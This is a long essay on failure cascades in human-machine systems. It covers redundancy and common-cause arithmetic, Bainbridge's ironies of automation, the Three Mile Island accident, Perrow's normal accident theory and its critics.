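# Failure cascades in human-machine systems and how automation moves risk

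## What a failure cascade is and how risk moves

A failure cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes or enables further failures in other parts of a system. When one power line trips, for example, its load shifts to nearby lines, which can then trip too. A clerk may enter a wrong figure that other departments then act on. The cascades that do serious harm mostly happen in sociotechnical systems, in which people, organisations, rules and machines together produce an outcome. The system behind an airline flight includes the aircraft and its computers, the pilots, the mechanics who serviced the engines, the controllers on the ground and the airline's manuals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system just as broadly, to include the data, the trained model, the procurement, the reviews and approvals, and the incentives of the people who build and run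 it.

Automation changes which of these parts does what. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the classic aim of automation as replacing people's manual control, planning and problem solving with devices and computers. The replacement is never complete, because people still design, maintain and watch the machine. People who have never seen it are also affected by the results. Failures that used to happen in the task itself can instead appear among any of these people.

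Whenever an organisation automates something, it needs to ask separately whether total harm went up or down and where the remaining risk is located. The location of risk includes where in the system failures now arise, who suffers them, how often they occur, how large they are, and who takes the blame. Automation often lowers total harm and changes the location of risk at the same time, and people easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

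### Three routes to multiple failure

In propagation, which is what most people mean by a "cascade", a fault in one part becomes the input of the next. Wiener's study for NASA, *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993), reprints a pilot's account of a small cascade. An airliner on autopilot was following the radio beam to a runway at Atlanta, about 15 nautical miles out. Following company procedure, the captain turned a knob to preset a heading in case they had to abandon the landing. Pushing the same knob makes the autopilot hold the present heading, and he pushed it without noticing, so the autopilot stopped following the beam. A small text display showed the change, but neither pilot read it. The steering bars on the main instrument stayed centred because the aircraft was on the heading the autopilot now held, and the drift was too small to see on the map display.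 By the time the other pilot caught the error, the aircraft was drifting towards the approach path of the parallel runway and a controller was calling to tell them.

Nothing had broken. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen while every component meets its specification, so not every cascade is a series of component failures.

In a common-cause failure, one event directly disables several safeguards that the designer had counted as independent, rather than the failure spreading from one to another. For example, a flood can disable both the main generator and the spare beside it, or one technician can miscalibrate all four sensors on the same afternoon. Electrical isolation stops many kinds of propagation, but it doesn't protect two generators in the same basement from a flood.

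Unrelated faults can also overlap by coincidence. How often they do depends a good deal on how long a fault goes undiscovered, so an overlap that looks like bad luck may be due to the maintenance schedule. Suppose a backup pump breaks silently about once in ten years. If the crew tests it once a year, a breakdown goes unnoticed for six months on average, and the pump is out of action about 5% of the time. With monthly tests, the figure is about 0.4%.

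Real accidents combine these routes. For instance, a common cause can disable the safeguards, and an ordinary fault that they would have stopped then propagates.

### The design philosophy before 1979

Until the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, engineers relied on two main ways to deal with unreliable parts of a system, including people. They gave each job to a person or a machine, depending on which did it better, and they duplicated anything that must not fail.

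The classic statement of the first answer is Fitts's list, a comparison of people with the machines of the day. Ten psychologists who planned a research programme for American air traffic control made the comparison in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951).

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
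| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Fitts and colleagues were more careful with their list than an engineer who takes it literally and assigns each task in a system to the better performer. They rated some of their statements as little better than informed opinion and pointed out that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. (Computers that learn from data now do well at several entries in the left-hand column, including pattern perception.) Fitts and colleagues also noted that a real decision would have to weigh cost, training and maintenance, which the list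 doesn't cover.

Their sharpest conclusion was that machines should monitor people. They considered four designs, ranging from full automation to human control with better displays, and the one that worried them was automatic control with a person standing by for emergencies. They argued that people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and that someone who has not been following the traffic cannot sensibly take charge of it in a crisis. They saw a better model in the railways, where staff kept the trains moving while automatic machinery did most of the guarding against collisions. They presented the case against human monitors as a hypothesis that still needed testing in various kinds of work, and the chairman of the sponsoring committee warned in his foreword that not all readers would agree.

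In 1983 Bainbridge cited several writers who thought that dividing tasks by relative skill was no longer enough. That approach leaves out how the person and the computer work together, and how the person stays skilled and motivated once the machine does most of the work. She also described a cruder practice, in which the designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. This hardly follows Fitts's rule, since it takes no account of what people are good at.

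The second answer, duplication, has an attractive piece of arithmetic behind it. Take two safety channels, either of which can shut a process down, and suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands. Write p for that probability. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

p × p = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million. Two mediocre devices make one superb one, and a third would bring the figure to one in a billion.

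Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. The joint probability becomes

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051,

about one in 20,000, which is some fifty times worse than the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. The second channel is still worth having, because a single channel fails once in 1,000 demands, but it has bought a twentyfold improvement where the designer expected a thousandfold one. A third channel exposed to the same shared cause buys almost nothing: the joint rate stays at about one in 20,000. For the shared causes to matter no more than chance overlap does, β would have to fall to about 0.1%, and the way to lower it is to make the channels different from each other: different makers, different rooms, different people servicing them.

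Engineers knew this before 1979. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen date the first guideline on modelling the problem to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 and credit the nuclear industry with leading the field. The 5% above is only an illustration, but shared causes also matter in practice. When analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assess a lapse at a plant, they raise both the failure probability of the affected component and the probability that its redundant counterparts fail with it. In the Commission's experience, the second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the risk.

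β is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare, and a designer who leaves it out gets a much lower probability of failure. Kroll and colleagues complain that organisations multiply small component probabilities, some of them merely asserted by the manufacturer and valid only under proper maintenance, and then ignore the tiny product, which gives them a false sense of control. The multiplication is sound if it includes shared causes, but misleading if it assumes that failures are independent. Automation can make that assumption less accurate, because a hundred copies of one program all make the same mistake when given the same input, whereas a hundred clerks make different mistakes on different days.

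### Four ways in which risk moves

Automation first moves risk from doing a task to monitoring it. Bainbridge wrote that the operator of an automated process is left to check that the machine works correctly and, if it does not, to call someone more experienced or take over. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, found that pilots of the new airliners had less physical work but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. The pilot's error changes from steering badly to failing to see that the autopilot is steering badly, which can go on for some time before anyone notices.

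Some systems use the arrangement that Fitts and colleagues preferred, in which the machine monitors the person. Ground proximity warning systems, for example, alert a crew that is about to fly a working aircraft into terrain. According to Wiener, early models gave many false alarms and left crews unsure what had triggered them, but overall the systems were highly effective against a type of accident that had been a persistent problem for airlines in the 1970s. Total harm fell because the new risk, that a crew would wrongly doubt an alarm, was much smaller than the old one.

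Risk also moves from operators to designers, maintainers or the public. Bainbridge held that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she conceded that there was little evidence. People who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them, because some types of error are easier to report than others and the origin of an error is often disputed. Fitts and colleagues had made a similar point about maintenance in 1951. A technician who miscalibrates an automatic device has much the same effect as an operator who mishandles a manual one, so switching to automatic equipment would not remove all human error.

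When risk moves to the public, the people who bear it may not know that the machine exists. Kroll and colleagues cite an American program that selected patients for extra care, using their past health costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients spend less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the program systematically underestimated how ill they were. Its developers had worried explicitly about bias but missed it in their choice of that variable. The harm from this design fault fell on patients. The example does not establish whether those patients did worse than they would have if doctors had chosen case by case.

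Automation can also replace frequent small failures with rare large ones. In an invented example, an office's clerks make 200 errors a year at a cost of 1 unit each, for an annual loss of 200 units. Management installs a program that makes none of these errors but fails badly about once in 20 years, at a cost of 3,000 units. The average loss falls by a quarter, to 3,000 ÷ 20 = 150 units a year, but the loss in the worst year rises from 200 units to 3,000, or 15 times as much.

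Whether that is a good trade depends on the units. If they are injuries, there is a strong case for it, because fewer people get hurt. If they are thousands of pounds and the firm has only a million in reserve, the first failure bankrupts it.

The firm will also find it hard to learn whether the trade was as good as it thought. Automation breaks even here at one failure in 15 years. If the true rate is one in ten, the average loss is 300 a year, and automation has increased the risk by half as well as moved it. Yet if failures occur at random, the firm still has a 37% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 61% if the true rate is the hoped-for one in 20. Ten years without a failure is therefore only weak evidence that the trade was a good one, whereas the clerks' error rate was clear within a couple of months.

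It is less certain how often real automation follows this pattern. Wiener and his colleague Renwick Curry concluded from field studies at airlines that computer-controlled flight may remove the small errors of manual flying and open the way to large blunders. Wiener then reported evidence against his own hypothesis. He and others had compared crews in a simulated flight, some in a traditional DC-9 and some in the computerised MD-88 from the same family, and two independent analyses found no statistically significant difference in the severity of their errors. That result is evidence against the idea that automated cockpits make everyday errors worse, but it is much weaker evidence about blunders so rare that a simulator session would probably not contain one. Fitts and colleagues offered a little evidence from outside aviation. They mentioned automatic telephone exchanges that broke down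 completely in disasters, when, according to informed opinion, human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. They doubted that one could generalise from this.

The total number of accidents can rise even when the machines become no less safe. Wiener cited a projection that if the rate of losses per flight stayed constant, growing traffic would lead to 25 or 30 wrecked airliners a year worldwide, about one every two weeks.

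Finally, blame can move from the people who control a system to the people operating it. Kroll and colleagues recall that Ralph Nader attacked the car industry in 1965 for blaming crashes on reckless drivers, and they argue that much current work on AI safety pushes responsibility onto front-line developers and end users in the same way. In aviation, a widely quoted study that Wiener cites attributed about 70% of airliner losses to crew error. That figure depends partly on how far back investigators trace the causes. The pilot who described the drift at Atlanta attributed it to the crew's failure to keep checking the mode display, but he also wrote that airlines should not accept aircraft with knobs that do different things depending on how far in they are pushed. An airline that acts only on the first explanation will retrain its pilots but leave the knob design unchanged.

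## Three Mile Island and the theory of normal accidents, 1979–1999

Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed twelve people to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), put some of the blame on the crew and some on what had misled it. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had advised the commissioners, thought they had missed the point, and he developed his disagreement into an influential theory of why some systems are bound to fail.

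### The accident of 28 March 1979

The plant stands on an island in the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. Its reactors have two separate loops of water. In the primary loop, water flows through the core, where splitting uranium atoms heat it, and high pressure keeps it from boiling. In the steam generators, it passes its heat to the feedwater in the second loop, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. A large tank, the pressuriser, holds a cushion of steam that regulates the primary pressure. The main danger is that the core loses its water, overheats and melts.

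Early that morning a maintenance crew was clearing a clogged line in the equipment that purifies the feedwater for the second reactor. Water probably leaked into the compressed air that operated the equipment's valves, as it had at least twice before, and the valves shut. At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped.

At first the automatic systems worked as designed. They shut down the turbine within two seconds. The primary water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let off steam and water. After eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6% as much heat as before, enough to wreck the core if nothing carried it away.

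The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, when the pressure had fallen far enough, but it stuck open. The plant had added an indicator light after the valve failed once before, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open or close. The signal to close had gone out, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. Water drained through it for the next two hours and 22 minutes.

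Meanwhile, three emergency feedwater pumps had started, and an operator noted that they were running. No water reached the steam generators because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was closed, possibly since a test of the pumps two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and the investigators never learned why the crew missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator found the closed valves and opened them. The commissioners concluded that the delay made no significant difference, apart from distracting the crew.

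About four and a half minutes into the accident, an operator made the decision that ruined the core. As pressure in the primary loop fell, emergency pumps had automatically started forcing 1,000 gallons of water a minute into it. The control room had no gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressuriser, which was climbing. They had learned in training to fear a "solid" system, one so full of water that no steam cushion remains and the pressure is hard to control. Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, therefore shut down one pump and throttled the other, leaving less than 100 gallons a minute.

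The pressuriser was filling although the loop was losing water. With the relief valve open, the pressure dropped so low that water elsewhere in the loop began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser. The operators saw the level rise further and drained off still more water.

Other readings pointed to a leak, but each had an innocent explanation. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F. One procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, but a valve had been leaking for weeks, so the crew was used to high readings. The pumps that circulated water through the core shook violently because they were now pumping steam as well as water, and the operators switched them off to prevent damage, as their training required. More than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes, and the printer that logged them fell an hour and a half behind.

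At 6:22 a.m. the crew closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was, and Frederick testified at one point that the operators could think of nothing else to try. They took almost another hour to restore the emergency flow, and by then much of the core had stood dry. Over a third of the core melted, according to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019).

The harm to the public was small because the containment building held nearly all the dangerous material. The commissioners cited one projection of an average of 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the two million people within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. They judged the main health effect to be severe but short-lived mental stress. The owners had lost a plant, and cleaning it up, repairing it and replacing its electricity in the meantime would cost at least a billion dollars.

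### People-related problems

The Kemeny Commission, named after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny, wrote that the fundamental problems were "people-related" and that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Physics Today used the phrase in its headline, *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. Newspapers had been blaming human error since April. In Elish's view, this made the operators a moral crumple zone, people who absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

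The commissioners used "people" broadly, to include the utility, the reactor's manufacturer (Babcock & Wilcox) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Kemeny Commission's detailed findings concern design and management at nearly every step. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that the reactor would keep losing water until someone closed the backup valve. Some relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel. The engineering firm that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility changed nothing.

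In September 1977 a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling for the same reason. The core survived because the plant was running at only 9% of full power and the crew stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memorandum that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. He asked the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none in the 13 months before Three Mile Island. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, had separately analysed the misleading combination of rising water level and falling pressure, and both the manufacturer and the regulator had his analysis.

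The commissioners' account of how designers had divided the work between machines and people explains much of this. Designers and regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a very large pipe, which would empty the reactor too fast for anyone to react, so they automated the response. Small leaks develop slowly, and their outcome could depend on what the operators did. Operators were left to handle these more ambiguous accidents with little training and poor instruments. The *Reactor Safety Study*, the government's own risk analysis, had found that small leaks were much more frequent than large ones and could do the same damage. Using its figures, the commissioners calculated that American reactors had already run long enough for an accident like this one to be expected.

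Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, thought his colleagues had gone beyond their evidence. In a supplement to the report, he wrote that they had studied one plant and drawn conclusions about an industry, and that they had criticised "attitudes" they could not examine directly. American commercial reactors had run for 480 reactor-years without any identifiable effect on the public's physical health. But he accepted that safety analysts had paid too little attention to operators' ability to defeat a safety system.

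### Perrow's theory

Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents before the commission asked for his help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. The commissioners had called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", given the deficiencies they had found. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, agreed that it was inevitable but disagreed about why, arguing that deficiencies on this scale are ordinary in large plants. Ammonia plants, a mature part of the chemical industry, shut down ten or eleven times a year on average. Reforms could remove particular faults, but in a system of this kind some other combination of faults would eventually get past the defences.

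Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) opens with a person trying to get to a job interview. The coffee pot cracks, and in the rush that follows, the person locks the car keys inside the house. The neighbour's car has a broken generator. There is a bus strike, so every taxi is taken. Each mishap had a backup, but the backups failed too, two of them because of the strike. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way these failures were connected.

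Perrow first sorts failures by size. An incident damages only a part or a unit, such as a steam generator, while an accident disables a larger subsystem or the whole system. He then divides accidents by whether the designers had foreseen how they could happen. In a component failure accident, one or more failures cause harm in a way somebody had anticipated, as when a wing breaks and the aircraft falls. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way nobody had anticipated. Perrow also calls these normal accidents because they arise from the nature of the system, not because they are common. Most accidents, even in dangerous industries, are component failure accidents.

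Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which is how much the system's parts can affect each other in unplanned or hard-to-see ways. It increases when one component serves two purposes, when unrelated equipment shares a room or a pipe, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs, as they did from the pressuriser. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where everybody can see unfinished goods piling up behind a stopped station.

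The second property is tight coupling, meaning little slack or time between one event and its effect on the next part. Steps must follow in a fixed order, and the only substitutes are the ones the designers built in. Perrow noted that the steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas operators of other manufacturers' reactors of a different type had 15 or 30.

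Perrow placed whole industries on a grid of the two properties, and worked out what each position demands of management.

| | Mostly linear interactions | Mostly complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport: central control works | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions: the demands conflict |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office: central or local control works | Universities, mining, research firms: local discretion works |

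Perrow's argument centres on the conflict in the top right-hand cell, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the people nearest to a strange event need freedom to investigate and improvise. But tight coupling leaves no time to deliberate, and an improvised step in one place can cause damage in another, so everyone must follow a drilled sequence under central control. Perrow held that no organisation can do both at once. The operators at Three Mile Island had learned their first responses until they were almost automatic, which helped in a familiar shutdown but hindered them when they had to work out why the readings contradicted each other.

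Perrow's theory does not by itself imply that any technology should be shut down. To decide that, he also considered how many people an accident could harm and what it would cost to do without the technology. He divided victims into four groups (operators, users, bystanders and future generations) and gave heavy weight to risks that fall on people who never chose them. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted some shipping and genetic engineering, and kept and improved chemical plants and aviation.

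### Safeguards as a source of accidents

Perrow pointed out that a second device adds parts, and with them new interactions, whereas calculations of the benefit of duplication assume that it only adds protection. The valve that drained the reactor at Three Mile Island was there to protect it from excess pressure, and a test of the emergency pumps may have disabled them. Later in the accident, the staff avoided a backup cooling system because they expected it to leak radioactive water. Perrow reported that operators at another plant followed instructions, introduced after the accident, to keep the emergency cooling running, but that this proved dangerous and the authorities moved the rule back towards the old one.

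Perrow's book also describes the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where part of the fuel melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant flow. The metal came from a plate that the designers had added late as a safety measure. Safety devices can also lead people to take more risks. Perrow described ships' officers who used radar, a device for avoiding collisions, to go faster in fog and shorten their voyages.

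None of these cases shows that the safeguard did more harm than good over its lifetime, and Three Mile Island is a strong example of a safeguard that would have helped. The commissioners found that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the automatic emergency pumps alone. A new safeguard is worth adding only if it prevents more accidents than its own failures and side effects cause, and a designer who counts only the accidents it prevents will install too many.

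### High reliability organisations

If Perrow was right about the conflict between central and local control, some organisations should not have worked as well as they did. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the organisational psychologist Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist, studied such organisations together at the University of California, Berkeley. They chose air traffic control, a large electricity company with a nuclear plant, and the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

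Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, begin from the view that most organisations of this kind eventually fail spectacularly. An aircraft carrier's flight deck seems especially prone to such failure. Aircraft take off from and land on a moving runway, within a few metres of fuel and weapons. Much of the crew is very young and leaves within a few years. The operation is so complicated that nobody, on or off the ship, knows every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely.

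The researchers expected a carrier, with its steep formal hierarchy, to be run by the book, and were surprised by how flexible it was. During intense flying, whoever had the relevant experience made the decisions, regardless of rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend flying at once if he saw danger, and was not punished if he was wrong. The people bringing an aircraft in talked constantly over several channels. Much of this talk seemed redundant, but experienced crew listened for departures from the usual pattern.

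La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini described something similar in air traffic control in 1991. In quiet periods controllers worked under ordinary bureaucratic rules. When one of them became very busy, colleagues gathered behind the chair without being asked and watched for conflicts that the controller might miss. For emergencies they had rehearsed a third pattern, with assigned roles. This directly answers Perrow, because the same people switched between central control and local discretion as conditions changed. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with Roberts, suggested in 1987 how central control and local discretion could operate at the same time. If long training and shared stories give everyone the same assumptions, people can act on their own and still act consistently.

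Perrow could reply that air traffic control and aircraft carriers belonged elsewhere on his grid. He thought better organisation and equipment had already made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. On a carrier, a pilot who misses the arresting wire can fly round and try again, and the captain can suspend flights, but operators cannot pause a reactor that is losing water.

The research design also has a weakness: the Berkeley group studied organisations with good records, so it could not show that organisations with bad records lacked the practices it saw. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies looked at subunits, such as flight operations on a ship that also has to navigate, handle weapons and house thousands of people. Good practice may also not last. APSF (2003), a newsletter on safety in anaesthesia, gives the example of the submarine USS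 Greeneville, which surfaced under a Japanese training ship in 2001, killing nine people. Crew members did not question their captain's actions although their jobs required it, and in the newsletter's account a culture of reliability disappeared within hours.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tried to test the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal because it seemed to be the hardest case for Perrow's theory and the most favorable one for high reliability theory. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, leaders had strong reasons to put safety first, and military discipline allowed intensive training. Sagan searched declassified records and interviewed officers to look for the close calls that Perrow's theory would predict.

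He found many such incidents. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a command centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, but an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, because a satellite had come over the horizon while a test tape was simulating such an attack.

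In another of his cases, the air force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, as a backup. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. The bomber carried nuclear weapons. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. Its conventional explosives detonated, but there was no nuclear explosion. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both the station and the bomber at once, as it would have expected to in a Soviet attack.

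Sagan generalised this in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, which gives three reasons why adding redundancy can make a system less safe. An extra unit may introduce a common-cause failure, as the bomber could have at Thule. People may also relax because they expect a colleague to catch whatever they miss. Finally, managers who feel better protected may run the system harder, as the officers with radar did in fog.

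Sagan concluded that the record supported Perrow more than the high reliability school. He put particular weight on the fact that commanders, who had careers and budgets to protect, often hid close calls or presented them as proof that the system worked. This is good evidence that such organisations do not reliably learn from near misses, but weaker evidence that catastrophe was likely. Sagan selected his cases because something had gone wrong, and he could not compare them with the number of alerts in which nothing did. Every sequence he describes also stopped short of catastrophe. A high reliability theorist can attribute the officer's arrival on the runway to a well-run air force, while Perrow's supporters attribute it to luck, and the two theories do not give different predictions of how often that officer would arrive in time.

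### Measurement, accident rates and Hopkins's critique

Perrow admitted that he had placed industries on the grid by his own judgement and that nobody had a reliable way to measure complexity or coupling. A critic can therefore always reclassify an awkward case, for example by suggesting that air traffic control is safe because it was never very complex. One of the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins's main criticisms was that the theory's concepts were ill-defined. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he also argued that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and appears to be wrong in some crucial respects.

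Comparing plants within a single industry gives a better test of Perrow's theory. Frank Wolf counted the possible states of the processing units at American oil refineries and reported in 2001 that the more complex refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. This broadly supports Perrow, but a complex refinery also has more equipment that can leak, and a count of releases does not distinguish system accidents from simple failures such as burst pipes.

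Comparing whole industries is harder still. Perrow's grid puts mining in a safe cell, yet mining has killed far more workers than nuclear power has. That doesn't refute his theory, which concerns the kind of accident and not the total number of deaths. But it limits the grid's use to a regulator, because "inevitable in the long run" is true of anything with a constant chance of failure, however small. A regulator needs to know the accident rate, which can't be estimated precisely from one accident. A single accident in about 400 reactor-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between one in 70 reactor-years and one in 16,000. For the 72 reactors then operating in the United States, that range runs from about one such accident a year to about one every 220 years.

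In 1981 Perrow counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island and expected about 16 more within five years. His forecast is difficult to check because he included near accidents. No American commercial reactor had another core meltdown in the rest of the century. His broader warning that the harm could easily have been far larger remains untested. The industry had meanwhile changed its training, its instruments and the way it shared operating experience, so even a clean record can't show that he was wrong about the plants of 1979.

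Hopkins went on to attack the theory's best case in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), arguing that management failures, above all the failure to pass on information, are enough to explain the accident. An earlier incident at Davis-Besse had shown what would happen and engineers had written it down, so the interaction was foreseeable. Hopkins also thought this explanation clears the operators of blame as effectively as Perrow's.

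Perrow had answered the objection twenty years earlier. He wrote that warnings look clear only afterwards, when investigators search the wreckage for a signal that someone ignored. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. The Davis-Besse memorandum stalled at Babcock & Wilcox partly because some of its experts feared that leaving the emergency pumps on really would fill the system completely with water. When a colleague asked a manager about it beside a water cooler, the manager said there was no problem, and the colleague walked away unsure which problem he meant. The manager later told the commission that communication had not failed and that the matter had simply ranked below safety work the regulator had demanded. Perrow thought he was right. Perrow also agreed with critics who blamed bad management for other disasters, such as the gas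 leak at Bhopal and the wreck of the Exxon Valdez, and said in the 1999 edition of his book that these had not been system accidents.

Perrow's reply explains why one memorandum among thousands gets lost, but this one was unusual because it described a real event in the same type of reactor, and an engineer at another organisation had independently reached the same conclusion. A company that required somebody to settle such questions by a fixed date would have had a good chance of settling this one. Hopkins therefore has the stronger argument about whether this particular accident was foreseeable. This does not refute Perrow's claim about the next combination of failures, for which no memorandum exists, but Three Mile Island cannot serve as proof of that claim.

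## People set to watch machines, 1983–2014

At Three Mile Island, designers had automated the response to a large pipe break and left slow, ambiguous leaks to the operators. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation tends to divide work this way, and that people are poorly placed to do the part left to them. Over the next three decades, psychologists found strong evidence for her claim that people are bad at watching machines, but more mixed evidence that they forget how to work without them.

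### Bainbridge's ironies

Besides designers' errors and the tasks they leave unautomated, Bainbridge's ironies concern automation's effect on the operator. Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust a control and when. An experienced process operator brings the plant smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed changes, whereas a novice overshoots one way and then the other. After watching an automatic controller for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. He will probably have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. He may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own last correction.

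*Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes a cruise ship accident that followed this prediction closely. Barry Strauch, who worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, took part in the investigation. The captain and his deputy gave the automatic navigation system the wrong sea conditions, widened its steering limits to stop the alarms, and left the bridge. The second mate did not know about these settings. When the ship began turning too sharply, he switched to manual steering, as operators learn to do, and made each swing larger than the last. The ship tilted 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

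As a remedy, Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. (At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched to manual.) She expected some managers to find this idea laughable and told them to provide simulators instead. A primitive simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but only an expensive, realistic one can teach fast and accurate reactions.

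Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, which later generations would lack. Simulators help only partly, because they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She therefore wanted training to cover general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. Because operators get the least practice on the most reliable systems, those systems may need the largest training budgets.

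Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks the current picture. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up a set of predictions and decisions, which is more useful than a list of readings but takes time to form. Her remedies depended on how much time a failure allows:

- If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight cannot do this.
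- If the failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response will do. If engineers cannot build a reliable one and the costs of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.
- If the process can wait several minutes, the operator can work out what is happening.
- In between, thoroughly drilled responses can buy time, but only if the training covers every category of failure.

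Automatic control can also hide a developing fault, because a controller that keeps correcting for it holds the readings steady until the controller reaches its limit. In 1985, a Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines over the Pacific. As Strauch recounts, the autopilot kept the aircraft on course by steering harder and harder against the unequal thrust. When the autopilot reached its limit and could no longer control the aircraft, the 747 entered a steep spiral dive. The pilots recovered and landed in San Francisco. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, and to fail obviously. She rejected "graceful degradation", in which performance declines gradually, because people have trouble noticing the decline.

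She recommended alarms for rare events in general, with further alarms to show when the first ones had failed. She saw that too many flashing lights would confuse people, as they had at Three Mile Island. People also silence false alarms. According to Strauch, investigators traced a 1987 train crash that killed 16 people to operators who had silenced an alarm.

Bainbridge's last irony is that a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then asks a person to check its decisions as it makes them. The person can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for making the decisions, it is unclear why it should be adequate for checking them. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". She proposed making the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, although this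 loses some of the efficiency the company bought it for.

"Impossible" is too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A pilot who cannot calculate the cheapest route across an ocean can still see that a proposed route passes through a thunderstorm. Her argument is strongest where a bad decision looks much like a good one until its consequences appear.

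### Watching for rare failures

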